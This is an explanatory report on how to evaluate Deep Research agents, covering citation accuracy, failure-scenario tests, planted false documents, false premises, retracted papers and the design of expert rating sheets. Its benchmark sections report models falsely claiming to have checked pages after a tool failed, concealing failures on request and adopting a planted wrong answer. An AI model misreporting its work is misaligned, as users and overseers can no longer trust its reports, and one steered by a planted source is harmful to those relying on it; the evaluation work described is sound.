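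Perplexity's 97.5% for unsupported statements is much harder to believe. Its answers averaged 30 statements with 0.2 citations each, or about six citations, of which three or four (58%) were accurate. About seven statements per answer were relevant. If 97.5% of those had no support, nearly all the accurate citations must be attached to irrelevant statements. But according to the model's instructions, sentences with a citation are almost always relevant.

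An independent study also points to a lower figure. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked the claims that six agents made during their research and in their final reports. On questions selected for being difficult, they classed 9.8% of Perplexity's claims as fabricated and 12.2% as cited to the wrong source. Their method also accepts support from pages that the agent read but didn't cite, but that hardly explains a gap of this size.

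GPT-5's column contains 87.5 three times and 12.5 (100 minus 87.5) once. Averages over hundreds of answers are unlikely to match like this by chance, so it may be a copying error. The table is better evidence that these failures were common in 2025 than of how the products ranked.

### When the failure leaves no sign in the report

Where a failure shows only in the record of the agent's searches, the evaluator can decide in advance which step fails.

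Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks on this principle in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. The model receives a user's request and the result of a tool call that has already failed, such as a browser timeout. The reviewer also sees what evidence a claim of success would need, what the model could try next and what help it could still offer. If the model then claims to have checked the page, the reviewer knows the claim is false.

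The 100 tasks cover five kinds of failure: a page that won't load, a missing attachment, code that fails to run, a refused permission and out-of-date data. Each failure appears under five prompt conditions, with four tasks per combination. One condition is neutral. In the others, the user expects a particular answer, is in a hurry, demands a choice between fixed options or wants the failure concealed.

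Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people scored all 3,600 responses. When told only to be accurate and helpful, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses. Adding an instruction to be open about limitations reduced this to 9.3%. The third set required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, which reduced it to 0.8%. Invented details fell from 28.3% to 14.3% and then 0.8%. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the models weren't just refusing to help.

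The rate of false success varied widely between prompt conditions. In the first three models tested, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, it was 85% when the user demanded a choice and near zero under the neutral, urgent and expected-answer conditions. The average over all five conditions was 28.5%, so the rate for requests to conceal the failure must have been just under 58%. A test with only neutral requests would have found almost no false successes. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because each condition used different tasks.

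The test has no controls in which the tool works, so it can't rule out that the four required fields might also make a model report problems after a successful search. The responses have only one set of labels, so agreement between reviewers can't be measured. Most of the tasks are single steps, much simpler than a Deep Research run. The method should still carry over to Deep Research. An evaluator could block one important page and check whether the report mentions that the agent couldn't read it.

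### One false document

*DRNOISE* (2026), by researchers at universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, tests how agents handle conflicting sources. The researchers wrote 100 tasks and ran each one twice with the same question and the same true records. The only difference was that one run included an added document that stated a wrong answer.

In one task, the agent must identify the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document names this supplier, so the agent has to combine the certificate and delivery records, which lead to Brindle Components. Separate payment and gate records confirm the answer. The added document is a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication. It looks like an ordinary article and contains no instructions to the agent.

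| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that changed to the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The same tasks are run with and without the false document, so an inability to solve them can't explain the drop. GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in each of the 100 runs with the false document, but it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches, compared with 7.1 without it. A general instruction to verify evidence raised its score only from 12 to 28 out of 100 in a single run. Telling it to check summaries against the underlying records raised the score to 64 or 67, but those instructions also warned it about the kind of trap it was facing.

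The drop is this large partly because the wrong answer is stated outright, while the right one takes several steps to work out. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a document that stated the right answer, GPT-5.4's score with the false document present rose from 12 to 63. The two rebate pages are closer to this version because both state their figure directly, so an evaluator shouldn't expect agents to fail on them as often as on the supplier task.

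The tasks also end in short answers, and the models ran in a research framework rather than as commercial products. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) extends the idea to full reports, including some by Gemini Deep Research, and counts a failure only if the report endorses the false conclusion. How authoritative the source appeared affected how often that happened, but adding more false documents after the first made little difference. Planting a page requires control over what the agent can search. Outside evaluators rarely have that control, but they can put the trap in files they give the agent, as some tests with consulting documents do.

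### False premises and questions with no answer

A false premise is easier to plant because it is part of the question. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes 889 questions without a valid answer, 486 of which contain a false premise. The others ask for something nobody knows or leave out necessary information. Each question takes two to five steps, and the flaw may be at the beginning, middle or end.

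The best of ten models declined to answer for the right reason in 42.9% of cases. Its rate was 55.4% when the flaw was in the last step but only about 30% when the flaw came earlier. The rest of the question seems to distract the model from the flaw. An evaluator who wants a demanding test should therefore put the false premise early and follow it with a sensible request, such as asking for a plan to combine two rebates when one of them doesn't exist.

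Search often made models worse at refusing correctly. Depending on the model, it undid between 20% and 67% of the correct refusals the model had given without searching, and it turned only 4% to 17% of the other responses into correct refusals.

The results also depend on what counts as failure. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as if they were valid, compared with 26.1% for Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen looks far safer by this measure, but it used up its eight searches without giving any answer on another 54.8%. GPT-5.4 declined for the right reason more often, on 25.2% of questions compared with 16.2% for Qwen.

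These figures probably understate what current products can do, because the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and gave them a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. But reasoning doesn't reliably help. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including some with false premises and outdated information, and found that reasoning training reduced appropriate refusals by 24% on average. In a manual check, 9 of 89 HopRefusalBench questions failed the benchmark's quality criteria, so some apparent failures may be due to flawed questions.

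### Retracted papers

A retraction is a natural trigger because an agent can look up the official status of the evidence. Retracted papers also remain easy to come across. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports on a random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 found in the scholarly database OpenAlex, 53% were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction.

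An evaluator would pick a retracted study that still appears in reviews, then write a question that asks for a summary of the evidence on its topic without naming the study. A good report leaves the study out or mentions the retraction. A report fails if it cites the study as support without a warning. The control question asks about a similar topic with no retractions.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score equal to 1 minus the share of supporting citations that go to retracted work without a warning. Retractions are so rare that an agent citing widely would score about 0.998 without checking anything, so the score is informative only on topics chosen for their retractions. It can mislead even on those topics, because a report with 50 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted trial without a warning, scores 0.98 even if its main recommendation rests on that trial. A pass/fail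 check is clearer for a question built around one known paper.

Controls matter here too, because models sometimes invent retractions. In a test described in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), two models wrongly declared sound articles retracted in 55 of about 49,000 responses. The rate was low, but such an error could harm the scientists involved. One response included a complete but fictitious retraction notice.

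### How hard should the questions be?

A question that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help compare them, so evaluators adjust the difficulty. For Perplexity's benchmark DRACO, Zhong and colleagues began with 1,000 requests from September and October 2025 on which the company's users had given a thumbs-down or otherwise seemed dissatisfied. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more demanding, for example by extending a question about executive pay at Google to Meta and Apple. After more filtering, 100 tasks remained.

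A thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong. DRACO's tasks are therefore difficult but not failure scenarios in the strict sense, and evaluators have to find the cause of a low score afterwards.

For each task, a specialist spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting the marking criteria with help from a language model, and a second specialist reviewed them. The researchers then ran a saturation test to check whether the task was already too easy. Perplexity's own agent did the task, and if it scored above 90%, the task went back to the first specialist. This happened to about 45% of the tasks. Two more experts did a final review and sent back about another 10%.

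Perplexity's agent came first on the company's own benchmark, although the saturation test probably worked against it by making tasks harder where it did well. Other choices may have helped it, since the tasks reflect what Perplexity's users ask for and the researchers modelled their additions on the kinds of request that tend to succeed on Perplexity. A fairer procedure would use agents from several developers for the saturation test and have an outside group choose the tasks.

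How many tasks exceed the 90% limit also depends on which model is the judge. Perplexity's best version scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only 50.4% with GPT-5.2. With a judge as strict as GPT-5.2, few tasks would have gone back for being too easy.

Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on a pool of existing questions and kept the 75 on which the agents made the most errors of the kinds under study. They created 25 more by changing one detail of a solvable question, such as a date, so that no answer fits, and checked each one by hand. The original question can serve as a control. Selecting questions that agents failed raises the failure rate, so the results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

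An evaluator should also keep some questions that today's agents pass. These questions can reveal when a new version fails at something the old one could do, although they help little in ranking agents.

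## What should the rating sheet ask, and on what scale?

A failure scenario comes with a description of a good report and a visible sign of a bad one. The rating sheet has to get several reviewers, working separately, to record that difference in the same way. Suppose the sheet for the heat pump question has only one line, "Rate the quality of the research from 1 to 5". One reviewer opens the utility's page, sees that the report missed the lower rebate and gives it a 2. Another likes the layout, opens no links and gives it a 4, which the instructions also allow.

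### Writing an item

Each item should cover only one quality. "The report is accurate and well sourced" has no right rating when the figures are right but the links lead to a vendor's blog. A reviewer will probably settle for a 3, and the developer then can't tell whether the accuracy or the sourcing was at fault.

An item should also name something that reviewers can point to in the report or its sources. If it uses words like "thorough", "insightful" or "rigorous", reviewers have to supply their own standard. Wang and colleagues had two language models check the same financial reports for specific and general points. On specific points, such as whether a report names a company's competitors and compares them on the same figures, agreement was 0.71 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). On ten general rules about flawed arguments, with terms like "overstated", median agreement was 0.16. For one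 rule, on leaving out a source's qualifications, one model flagged 341 passages of analysis and the other 25, with only 8 in common. Vague wording may not explain the whole gap, because finding faults is harder than finding content and the two models ran with different settings.

Even a specific item has borderline cases. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, a position paper by Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), borrows an example from image labelling, where the question "Is there a dog in this image?" becomes ambiguous if the picture shows a toy dog, half a dog or a wolf. The paper suggests having people collect ambiguous cases first, then adding a few of them, with answers, to the instructions. For the rebate question, one such case would be the report that warns only that "rebates vary".

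Brief examples in the item also help a little. When Sharma and colleagues added some in brackets, agreement between a model judge and experts rose by 1 to 4 points out of 100. Agreement fell by 15 to 22 points when they had a language model expand and rephrase the items.

Reviewers need a "cannot judge" option for cases such as a dead link or a tax question given to a heating engineer. Without it, many reviewers will choose the middle of the scale, and a 3 that means "no idea" can't be told apart from a 3 that means "average". Asking for a short reason discourages tired reviewers from using the option to avoid a hard rating. If several reviewers can't judge the same item, it probably needs a different expert or a saved copy of the page.

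### Agreement or a described scale?

Likert's format is convenient because the same five answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, fit almost any statement. The alternative is to write answers for each item that describe the quality being rated. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) illustrate the difference with a question about health. A survey can ask how far people agree that their health is excellent, or ask them to rate it from excellent to bad. The first version adds a step, because people must judge their health and then translate that judgement into a degree of agreement.

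"Disagree" can also be ambiguous. People may disagree that their health is "fair" because it is better or because it is worse. Similarly, a reviewer who disagrees with "The report gives a suitable amount of detail" may want more detail or less, and the developer needs to know which. A scale from "far too little" to "far too much" records this.

Another problem is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Saris and colleagues count more than a hundred studies that found it in some respondents. Possible explanations, each with some support, are politeness, deference to a researcher who seems to endorse the statement, and a habit of looking for reasons why a statement is true rather than false. Schrum and colleagues cite a case in which 60% of participants agreed with a statement and 60% also agreed with its negative version.

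Saris and colleagues compared agree/disagree scales with scales specific to the item in the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples in many countries. In one example, some people rated their agreement that doctors "usually" discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, others rated their agreement that doctors "rarely" do, and a third version used a scale from never to always for how often doctors do. People were assigned versions at random and answered questions on the same topics in more than one format, so the researchers could separate opinions from the effects of the format and from random error. The agree/disagree answers were of much lower quality. Earlier, smaller studies had mixed results, but a later literature review, *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, also reports higher measurement quality for scales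 specific to the item.

These surveys asked the public about their own opinions. A specialist paid to criticise a report is probably less inclined to agree out of politeness. But a hurried reviewer rating the statement "The conclusions follow from the evidence" may still look only for places where they do. "Disagree" is also just as ambiguous when an expert chooses it.

Likert mixed favourable and unfavourable statements as a precaution. According to Schrum and colleagues, this reduces the effect of acquiescence but can make the scale a worse measure of its subject, because a negative statement is often not the exact opposite of the positive one. They don't recommend for or against it. Described answers avoid the problem, but the evaluator has to write a new set for every item. Evaluators can average several of these items if they measure the same thing, as with Likert items.

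### How many points, and what is the middle for?

Likert used five points without a theoretical reason, and later research hasn't settled on a number. Schrum and colleagues cite one study that found scales with up to four points the least reliable and scales with seven to nine points the most reliable. Another found no benefit beyond six points, and a third put the best number between four and six. Schrum and colleagues recommend five to nine points, with fewer when the task is mentally demanding.

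Reading a long report and checking its sources is demanding, which favours a five-point scale over a seven-point one. Anchors, the descriptions of what each score means, are also easier to write for five points. If the evaluator can't describe a visible difference between a 5 and a 6 on a seven-point scale, reviewers can't be expected to find one.

The middle of an agreement scale is a neutral position. Schrum and colleagues note that it can improve reliability, since some people really have no opinion, but it also lets raters avoid thinking. On a described scale, the middle point has its own anchor, which needs careful wording because ratings are least stable there. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their ratings when asked again after a short time. Ratings near the ends of the scale were more consistent. Those users had no anchors,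 so expert reviewers with well-written ones may be more consistent.

### Which matters need a yes or no?

Yes-or-no questions work better than a graded scale for checking facts. Suppose a report for a homeowner contains 20 figures and only the tax credit is wrong. One reviewer gives it a 4 out of 5 for accuracy because 95% of the figures are right. Another gives it a 2 because that error would cost the homeowner more than errors in all the other figures combined. Both scores are reasonable, but neither shows which figure was wrong, as a yes-or-no question about the tax credit would.

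Good writing can also raise accuracy ratings. Psychologists have found that people tend to believe information that is easy to read and process. Elangovan and colleagues link this to the halo effect, where an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities. They reviewed 19 papers from Nature journals, The Lancet and the Journal of Medical Internet Research that used Likert ratings to assess ChatGPT. Nine used the ratings for factual correctness or completeness, four used them for perceptions, which Elangovan and colleagues considered appropriate, and six were unclear.

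The count is approximate. One of the nine used a questionnaire about a chatbot's usability, which isn't obviously about facts, while a study in which consultants rated "medical adequacy" was counted as unclear. But the practice is clearly common, and it can lead to conclusions such as "the model is as accurate as a doctor" when the ratings partly reflect how well the model writes. The paper recommends breaking a text into single facts and checking each one. This loses some information, because a reviewer can't judge whether an argument is coherent by checking its sentences one at a time.

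*HelpBench*, by Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026), avoids general ratings for similar reasons. It tests chat models on 450 questions about digital privacy and safety, adapted from Reddit posts. The questions have several valid answers, and what counts as accurate varies by question. The researchers therefore wrote a separate list of yes-or-no criteria for each question, with each criterion worth one, two, three or five points. Some criteria describe information that an answer should include, and others describe false or harmful statements that it should avoid.

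One question is how a "bridge", an unlisted way into the anonymity network Tor, can hide anything if governments can get hold of bridges too. The list awards 13 points for three correct statements and another 8 for avoiding two false ones. An off-topic answer would earn 8 of the 21 factual points, or 38%, just by not making the false statements. Deducting points for false statements would avoid this, although totals could then fall below zero.

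Some criteria are hard to judge even with yes-or-no answers. All of HelpBench's criteria were yes-or-no, but the correlation between the automatic rater's scores and the experts' was 0.96 for factual criteria and 0.78 for relevance and tone. An answer can overwhelm a worried reader to different degrees, and a yes-or-no rating hides the difference.

A binary check suits matters that a reviewer could settle by showing a colleague the passage, such as a figure, a date, a working citation or a required section. A graded scale suits matters of degree, such as how closely the advice follows from the findings or how much work the report leaves for the reader. Some subjects need both. For the utility's rebate, a binary check records whether the report gives it, and a graded item rates how the report handles the disagreement between the two pages.

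### Two answers or three

A compromise is to add "partly" to a yes-or-no check, as Sharma and colleagues did in ResearchRubrics. The benchmark has 101 requests in nine areas, from AI to consumer research, and 2,593 criteria, 20 to 43 per request. The work took over 2,800 hours. One person wrote each request and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. These experts had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

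Each criterion has a weight between -5 and 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark essentials, lower positive weights mark desirable extras, and negative weights mark faults. A satisfied criterion adds its full weight to the total, and a partly satisfied one adds half. The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose the weights are 5, 3, 2 and -4, and a report satisfies the first criterion, partly satisfies the second, misses the third and commits the fault. It scores (5 + 1.5 + 0 - 4)/10, or 25%.

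Nine experts and three models judged the same 303 reports by three Deep Research agents. Agreement between experts and models was 0.53 to 0.57 with three possible answers and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without distinguishing the agents any better.

But the two-answer figures come from the three-answer judgements, with "partly satisfied" counted as "not satisfied". Merging two answers removes every disagreement between them, so agreement can rise without any judgement improving. Here is an invented set of 100 judgements:

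| | Model: satisfied | Model: partly | Model: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: satisfied | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Experts: partly | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Experts: not | 1 | 4 | 15 |

The study's measure, macro F1, is the average of a score for each answer. That score is twice the number of cases in which both sides chose the answer, divided by the total number of times the two sides chose it. For "satisfied" that is 100/(60 + 57), or 0.85. "Partly" gets 0.32 and "not" gets 0.67, so the average is 0.61. If "partly" and "not" become one answer, that answer gets 0.80, "satisfied" stays at 0.85, and the average rises to 0.82 without any change in the judgements. This increase is about as large as the one in the study.

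A fairer test would give some reviewers a form with two answers and others a form with three. The low agreement seems to come mostly from the two answers other than "satisfied", since the figure for "satisfied" is the same in both calculations. That isn't surprising, because "partly" had no description. Reviewers might agree more on a middle answer that had one, but the study didn't test this.

Partial credit did not change the order of the agents. Gemini scored 67.7% with it and 61.5% without, OpenAI 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity 56.6% and 48.7%. Reviewers who only need to rank agents can probably leave "partly" off the scale for factual checks, but developers may want it to find points that a report only half explains.

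### Can an evaluator average the answers?

Graded answers are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. Jamieson (2004) argues in *Likert scales* that researchers shouldn't average such answers. Instead, they should report the median, the most common answer or the share of each answer, and use statistical tests based on ranks. Jamieson repeats a point from an earlier paper on statistical errors, that the average of "fair" and "good" isn't "fair-and-a-half", even if we number them 3 and 4.

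Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, takes the opposite side and addresses three common objections to tests based on means: the sample is too small, the data don't follow a normal distribution, and Likert answers are ordinal. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, a guide for medical educators, describes Norman's case as compelling. It reports that Norman used real and simulated data to show that these tests work with ordinal answers and are generally more robust than rank-based tests.

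Part of the disagreement comes from mixing two questions. The first is whether a statistical test will too often find a difference between agents when there isn't one. Researchers can check this with simulations, and Norman's argument is strong on this point. The second is whether a half-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which simulations can't settle. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, a later article for psychologists, also separates concerns about measurement from the assumptions of the tests.

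Schrum and colleagues take a middle position. They accept using means when each score is the sum of several related items and the data meet the test's other assumptions, but they advise caution with single items. They cite studies in which tests based on means gave more false positives with samples of 5 to 15, and others that found problems when answers bunch at one end of the scale. Both conditions are likely when a few experts rate the reports and give most of them a 4.

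For an evaluator, a bigger problem is what the average leaves out. Take two reports with invented ratings on five items.

| Item | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of the two rebate pages | 4 | 1 |
| Support for the recommendation | 4 | 4 |
| Certainty of the wording | 4 | 5 |
| Organisation | 4 | 5 |
| Readability | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| Median | 4 | 5 |

The means are equal, but B would leave the homeowner planning with the wrong rebate. Jamieson's median is worse here because it puts B ahead. The tie also depends on treating all steps on the scale as equal. If the step from 1 to 2 is worth three ordinary steps, the 1 becomes -1 and B's mean drops to 3.6. The evaluator can report a mean, but should show the separate answers next to it, especially the lowest ones.

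### Items from failures and items from good reports

A list of known failures is an obvious source of items. It keeps the sheet short and directs reviewers to faults that occur in practice, but it can't include faults that no one has noticed yet. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this about HelpBench, whose criteria penalise common bad advice but can't cover every misconception. A sheet based on the failures of 2025, for instance, would have included an item on invented references, but probably none on an agent presenting its own failed runs as a finding.

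The other approach is to turn the contents of a good expert report into items. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du et al., 2026) did this with 132 published expert reports. A language model drafted a task and a list of yes-or-no items from each report. It then checked the report against the list and started again if the report passed fewer than 90% of the items on information or analysis. People corrected the lists, and specialists spent over 400 hours reviewing them. The final lists contain 9,430 items, about 71 per task.

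Their most useful rule is that an item should contain the answer. With an item like "Gives reasons for labour loss in small cities", a reviewer who doesn't know the subject could accept any reason, even an invented one. If the item names the actual reason, a mismatch between workers and available jobs, the same reviewer can check for it. Numbers get their own items, with a margin of error only if the agent has to calculate them.

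The best agent, OpenAI's, passed 45.4% of the items: 40% on finding information, 50% on analysis and 89% on presentation. Good presentation did not guarantee good content, since the agent with the lowest total, Alibaba's Tongyi, passed 86% of the presentation items but only 23% of those on finding information. With any answer key taken from one expert's report, a failed item may only mean that the agent made a different, equally good choice. And because the score is the share of items passed, a report could include all of the expert's facts plus an invented one without losing points.

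RubricAtlas reduces dependence on one expert by using questions that recur across many reports. Wang and colleagues gave each question a few required results, and each result its own yes-or-no checks. The description of a result can also include a tempting substitute that doesn't count. For example, if the report should compare an oil producer with named competitors, a comparison with the industry average gets no credit.

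They then tested how much the choice of expert matters by keeping only the questions found in the report each task came from. The agents' average score rose by 10.5 points, and their ranking matched the ranking from the full list of questions only moderately (0.60, where 1 means the same order). When they picked one report at random for each type, a different agent came first in 24% of the draws. With ten reports per type, the questions covered 96% of the full list and the top agent never changed. These results are for Chinese financial research, and other fields may need more or fewer reports.

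A longer list would give most experts a poor score, because a typical expert report covers only about half of the questions for its type. An evaluator could require only the most common questions and treat the rest as extras. For a test built around known failures, I expect a few items from each source to work best, but the evidence doesn't include a direct comparison.

### A specimen sheet

The sheet below is for the Sacramento question and its two rebate pages, the state's ($3,000) and the utility's ($2,000). It is an illustration with invented figures, and nobody has tested its reliability or validity. Reviewers get the report, saved copies of both official pages and a short answer key for the tax credit.

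Items 1 to 5 have the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot judge".

| No. | Check | Counts as "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the report give the correct status of the federal tax credit? | The status matches the answer key for the day of the run |
| 2 | Does it give the utility's rebate as $2,000? | The figure appears anywhere in the text, with or without the state's figure |
| 3 | Does the page cited for the installation cost contain that cost? | The same figure or range is on the page; a missing citation is a "no" |
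| 4 | Does every rebate scheme in the report exist? | The reviewer can find an official page for each one, even if the scheme has closed |
| 5 | Does the report include questions for installers? | At least three questions that an installer could answer about this house |

Items 6 to 9 have five described points and "cannot judge".

| Point | 6. What does the report do with the two rebate figures? | 7. How well does its evidence support the main recommendation? | 8. Where is the wording firmer than the cited sources allow? | 9. What must the homeowner still do before calling an installer? |
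|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives one figure with no caveat, or neither | Gives no evidence, or evidence against it | In most of the main claims | Start the research again |
| 2 | Gives one figure and a general warning that rebates vary | Gives evidence only for other kinds of house | In two or more main claims, but not most | Redo a large part, such as the costs |
| 3 | Gives both and adopts one without a reason, or adopts neither | Gives relevant evidence but leaves out a necessary step | In one main claim | Look up one or two missing facts |
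| 4 | Gives both and adopts one with a reason | Includes every step but leaves an important assumption unstated | Only in minor claims | Pick out the useful parts from a long text |
| 5 | Does the same and explains how to confirm the amount | Includes every step and states the important assumptions | Nowhere | Nothing |

Item 10 is an open question: "What else in this report could harm someone who relied on it?" Reviewers can use it to record failures that the other items don't cover. If the same answer keeps coming up, the evaluator can turn it into an item for the next version.

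For item 8, the evaluator lists the main claims of each report beforehand, so all reviewers check the same ones. Items 2 and 6 overlap on purpose. A report that gives only the utility's figure passes the check but gets a 1 on item 6, because the homeowner won't know why the state's website shows a different amount. Adding the two items would count part of the same fault twice.

The matched control, a city where both pages list the same amount, needs a different item 6. For that city, the reviewer checks whether the report states the amount without suggesting a conflict. The original scale would penalise a good report for not mentioning a disagreement that doesn't exist.

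Before using the sheet, the evaluator should try it on a few reports. *Survey research in software engineering* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) lists expert reviews, focus groups, cognitive interviews and experiments as ways to test a questionnaire. A cognitive interview, in which a reviewer thinks aloud while answering, is probably the most useful for testing anchors. Two reviewers might both choose 3 on item 7, one because the report never estimates running costs and the other because its estimate comes from a weak source. The second reviewer is rating source quality, which needs its own item.

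## How do experts score the reports, and how are the scores combined?

Even a good rating sheet can produce bad scores if reviewers lack knowledge of the subject, recognise which agent wrote a report, or copy each other's judgements. The evaluator has to prevent this during scoring, then combine a few hundred sheets into a fair comparison of the agents.

### Choosing and preparing reviewers

Reviewers need to know the subject well enough to spot an error in a passage that reads smoothly. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a package of ready-made research procedures improves the work of AI agents. Six models had to plan an analysis of public data to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Two experts and four people with a general biomedical background rated 21 reports on seven-point scales.

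For one model, Kimi K2.6, the package raised the general reviewers' quality rating by 1.68 points but did not change the experts' overall rating. This result comes from only three reports, but it fits the researchers' explanation that general reviewers rewarded clarity and usability, while experts cared more about sample size and statistical assumptions.

Some evaluations require graders to have a degree in the subject. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used 46 contractors with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, paid them $35 an hour, and had three people grade each comparison. A separate team handled recruitment and could exclude a grader only for reasons unrelated to the results, such as failed attention checks or low agreement with the others. Without such a rule, an evaluator could drop reviewers for disliking the favoured agent. The team excluded one person, and restoring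 that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%.

Before the real session, all reviewers should rate the same two or three practice reports alone and then discuss where they differed. At least one should be a borderline case, because everyone will agree on a very bad report. The evaluator should leave the practice reports out of the results.

Yao and colleagues recommend giving experts training and practice examples, based on their own experience. Their two experts' ratings of the overall quality of the same report differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between reports written with the package (5.50) and without it (5.11). The scale had descriptions for 1, 4 and 7, and the middle one, "neutral or partially acceptable", leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

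### The scoring session

Reviewers shouldn't know which agent wrote a report. This was especially important in the biomedical study because the researchers' company publishes the package. The researchers removed model names, platform details and other obvious clues, gave each report a random code and kept the key from the reviewers. The reviewers may still have noticed differences, since the material included logs and scripts as well as finished text.

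Writing style can also reveal which agent wrote a report. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. They left the text unedited because changing it would have changed the work under review. An evaluator can at least put all reports in the same layout and delete product names. Asking reviewers at the end to guess which agent wrote each report also helps. If they guess much better than chance, the results need a warning.

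Each reviewer should get the reports in a different random order. An average report may look good after three poor ones, and a tired reviewer probably opens fewer links. Random order spreads these effects across the agents. For long reports, keeping all the answers to one question together and shuffling the agents within that group saves time, because the reviewer has to learn about each topic, such as Sacramento's rebates, only once.

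*DRBench Pro*, a benchmark that measures how much of a subject a report covers, used this kind of grouping to compare its automatic scores with expert opinion. Six agents each wrote one report on each of 12 research questions, for a total of 72. There were ten PhD-level raters, and for each question the same three rated all six reports. They gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality, without seeing the agents' names, the automatic scores or each other's ratings. The average of the three ratings was the reference for the comparison.

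The same three people rate all six reports on a question, so a strict reviewer lowers all six scores and leaves the order of the agents roughly intact. If each agent had its own reviewers, one agent could lose just because its reviewers were stricter. Comparing scores between questions is riskier because the three reviewers change, so the researchers compared the rankings within each question and averaged the results. The experts' overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the automatic score, where 1 means the same order, and 0.60 with a simple share of covered points.

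Reviewers should answer the binary checks before the graded items, so that they have opened the important sources before they judge the reasoning. They can't check everything in a report with 50 citations. Evaluators of the agent Step-DeepResearch were asked to verify only the main conclusions and figures that matter for the request, because checking every claim took too much labour and was often unreliable. For the heat pump report, reviewers would verify the tax credit, both rebates and the installation cost.

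Each low or surprising rating needs a written reason that cites a passage. A developer can do more with "the running costs come from a study of much larger houses" than with "weak evidence". Reasons also help the evaluator see whether two people disagree about the report or have understood the rating item differently.

How to settle disagreements between raters depends on the kind of item they are scoring. In *DRBench Pro*, two people separately labelled whether reports covered specific facts, and a third decided where they disagreed. The 1-to-10 ratings were averaged, which makes sense because a quality like depth is a matter of degree. In *ReportLogic* (2026), 25 people compared Deep Research reports on their logical quality, and an expert then reviewed the reports and the written reasons to produce one final label. Whatever the method, the evaluator should keep the original ratings, because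 the corrected ones don't show how much people disagreed.

#### Time and cost

Expert time is by far the largest expense. Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, worth about $86 at median wages. *ReportLogic* paid about $28 for each pair of reports. A small evaluation with 20 questions, four agents and three reviewers per report needs 240 scoring sheets. At 109 minutes and $86 each, they would take 436 hours and cost about $20,600. Producing the 80 reports would cost under $200 at $2.13 each, the average *DRBench Pro* paid for a report from OpenAI's o3 Deep Research.

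### Comparing reports instead of scoring them

The Step-DeepResearch team first asked people to give each report an overall score from 0 to 10, with three reports per question. The scores varied a lot between evaluators. The team also tried a scale from 0 to 3, but it was too coarse to show meaningful differences.

The team then switched to comparisons for its 70 general questions. An evaluator saw two reports without the agents' names and chose one of five answers: left better, right better, both good, both fair or both poor. The evaluator also scored completeness, depth, fit with the request and readability separately, and wrote a justification. The team found that comparisons gave more stable results and were more efficient.

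Both failed trials used a single overall score, so they are weak evidence against a scoring sheet with separate items and anchors. The team kept detailed criteria for finance and law, where experts wrote checklists and a fatal error could reduce a report's score to zero.

A win in a pairwise comparison doesn't show whether either report is usable. The Step-DeepResearch form partly addresses this by splitting ties into good, fair and poor, but it doesn't rate the winner's quality. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Comparing one new agent with five others on 10 questions takes 50 comparisons, while comparing all six with one another takes 150.

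GDPval avoids much of that by comparing each model with a human professional. On 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a professional, and explained their choices. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. A win for the model counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

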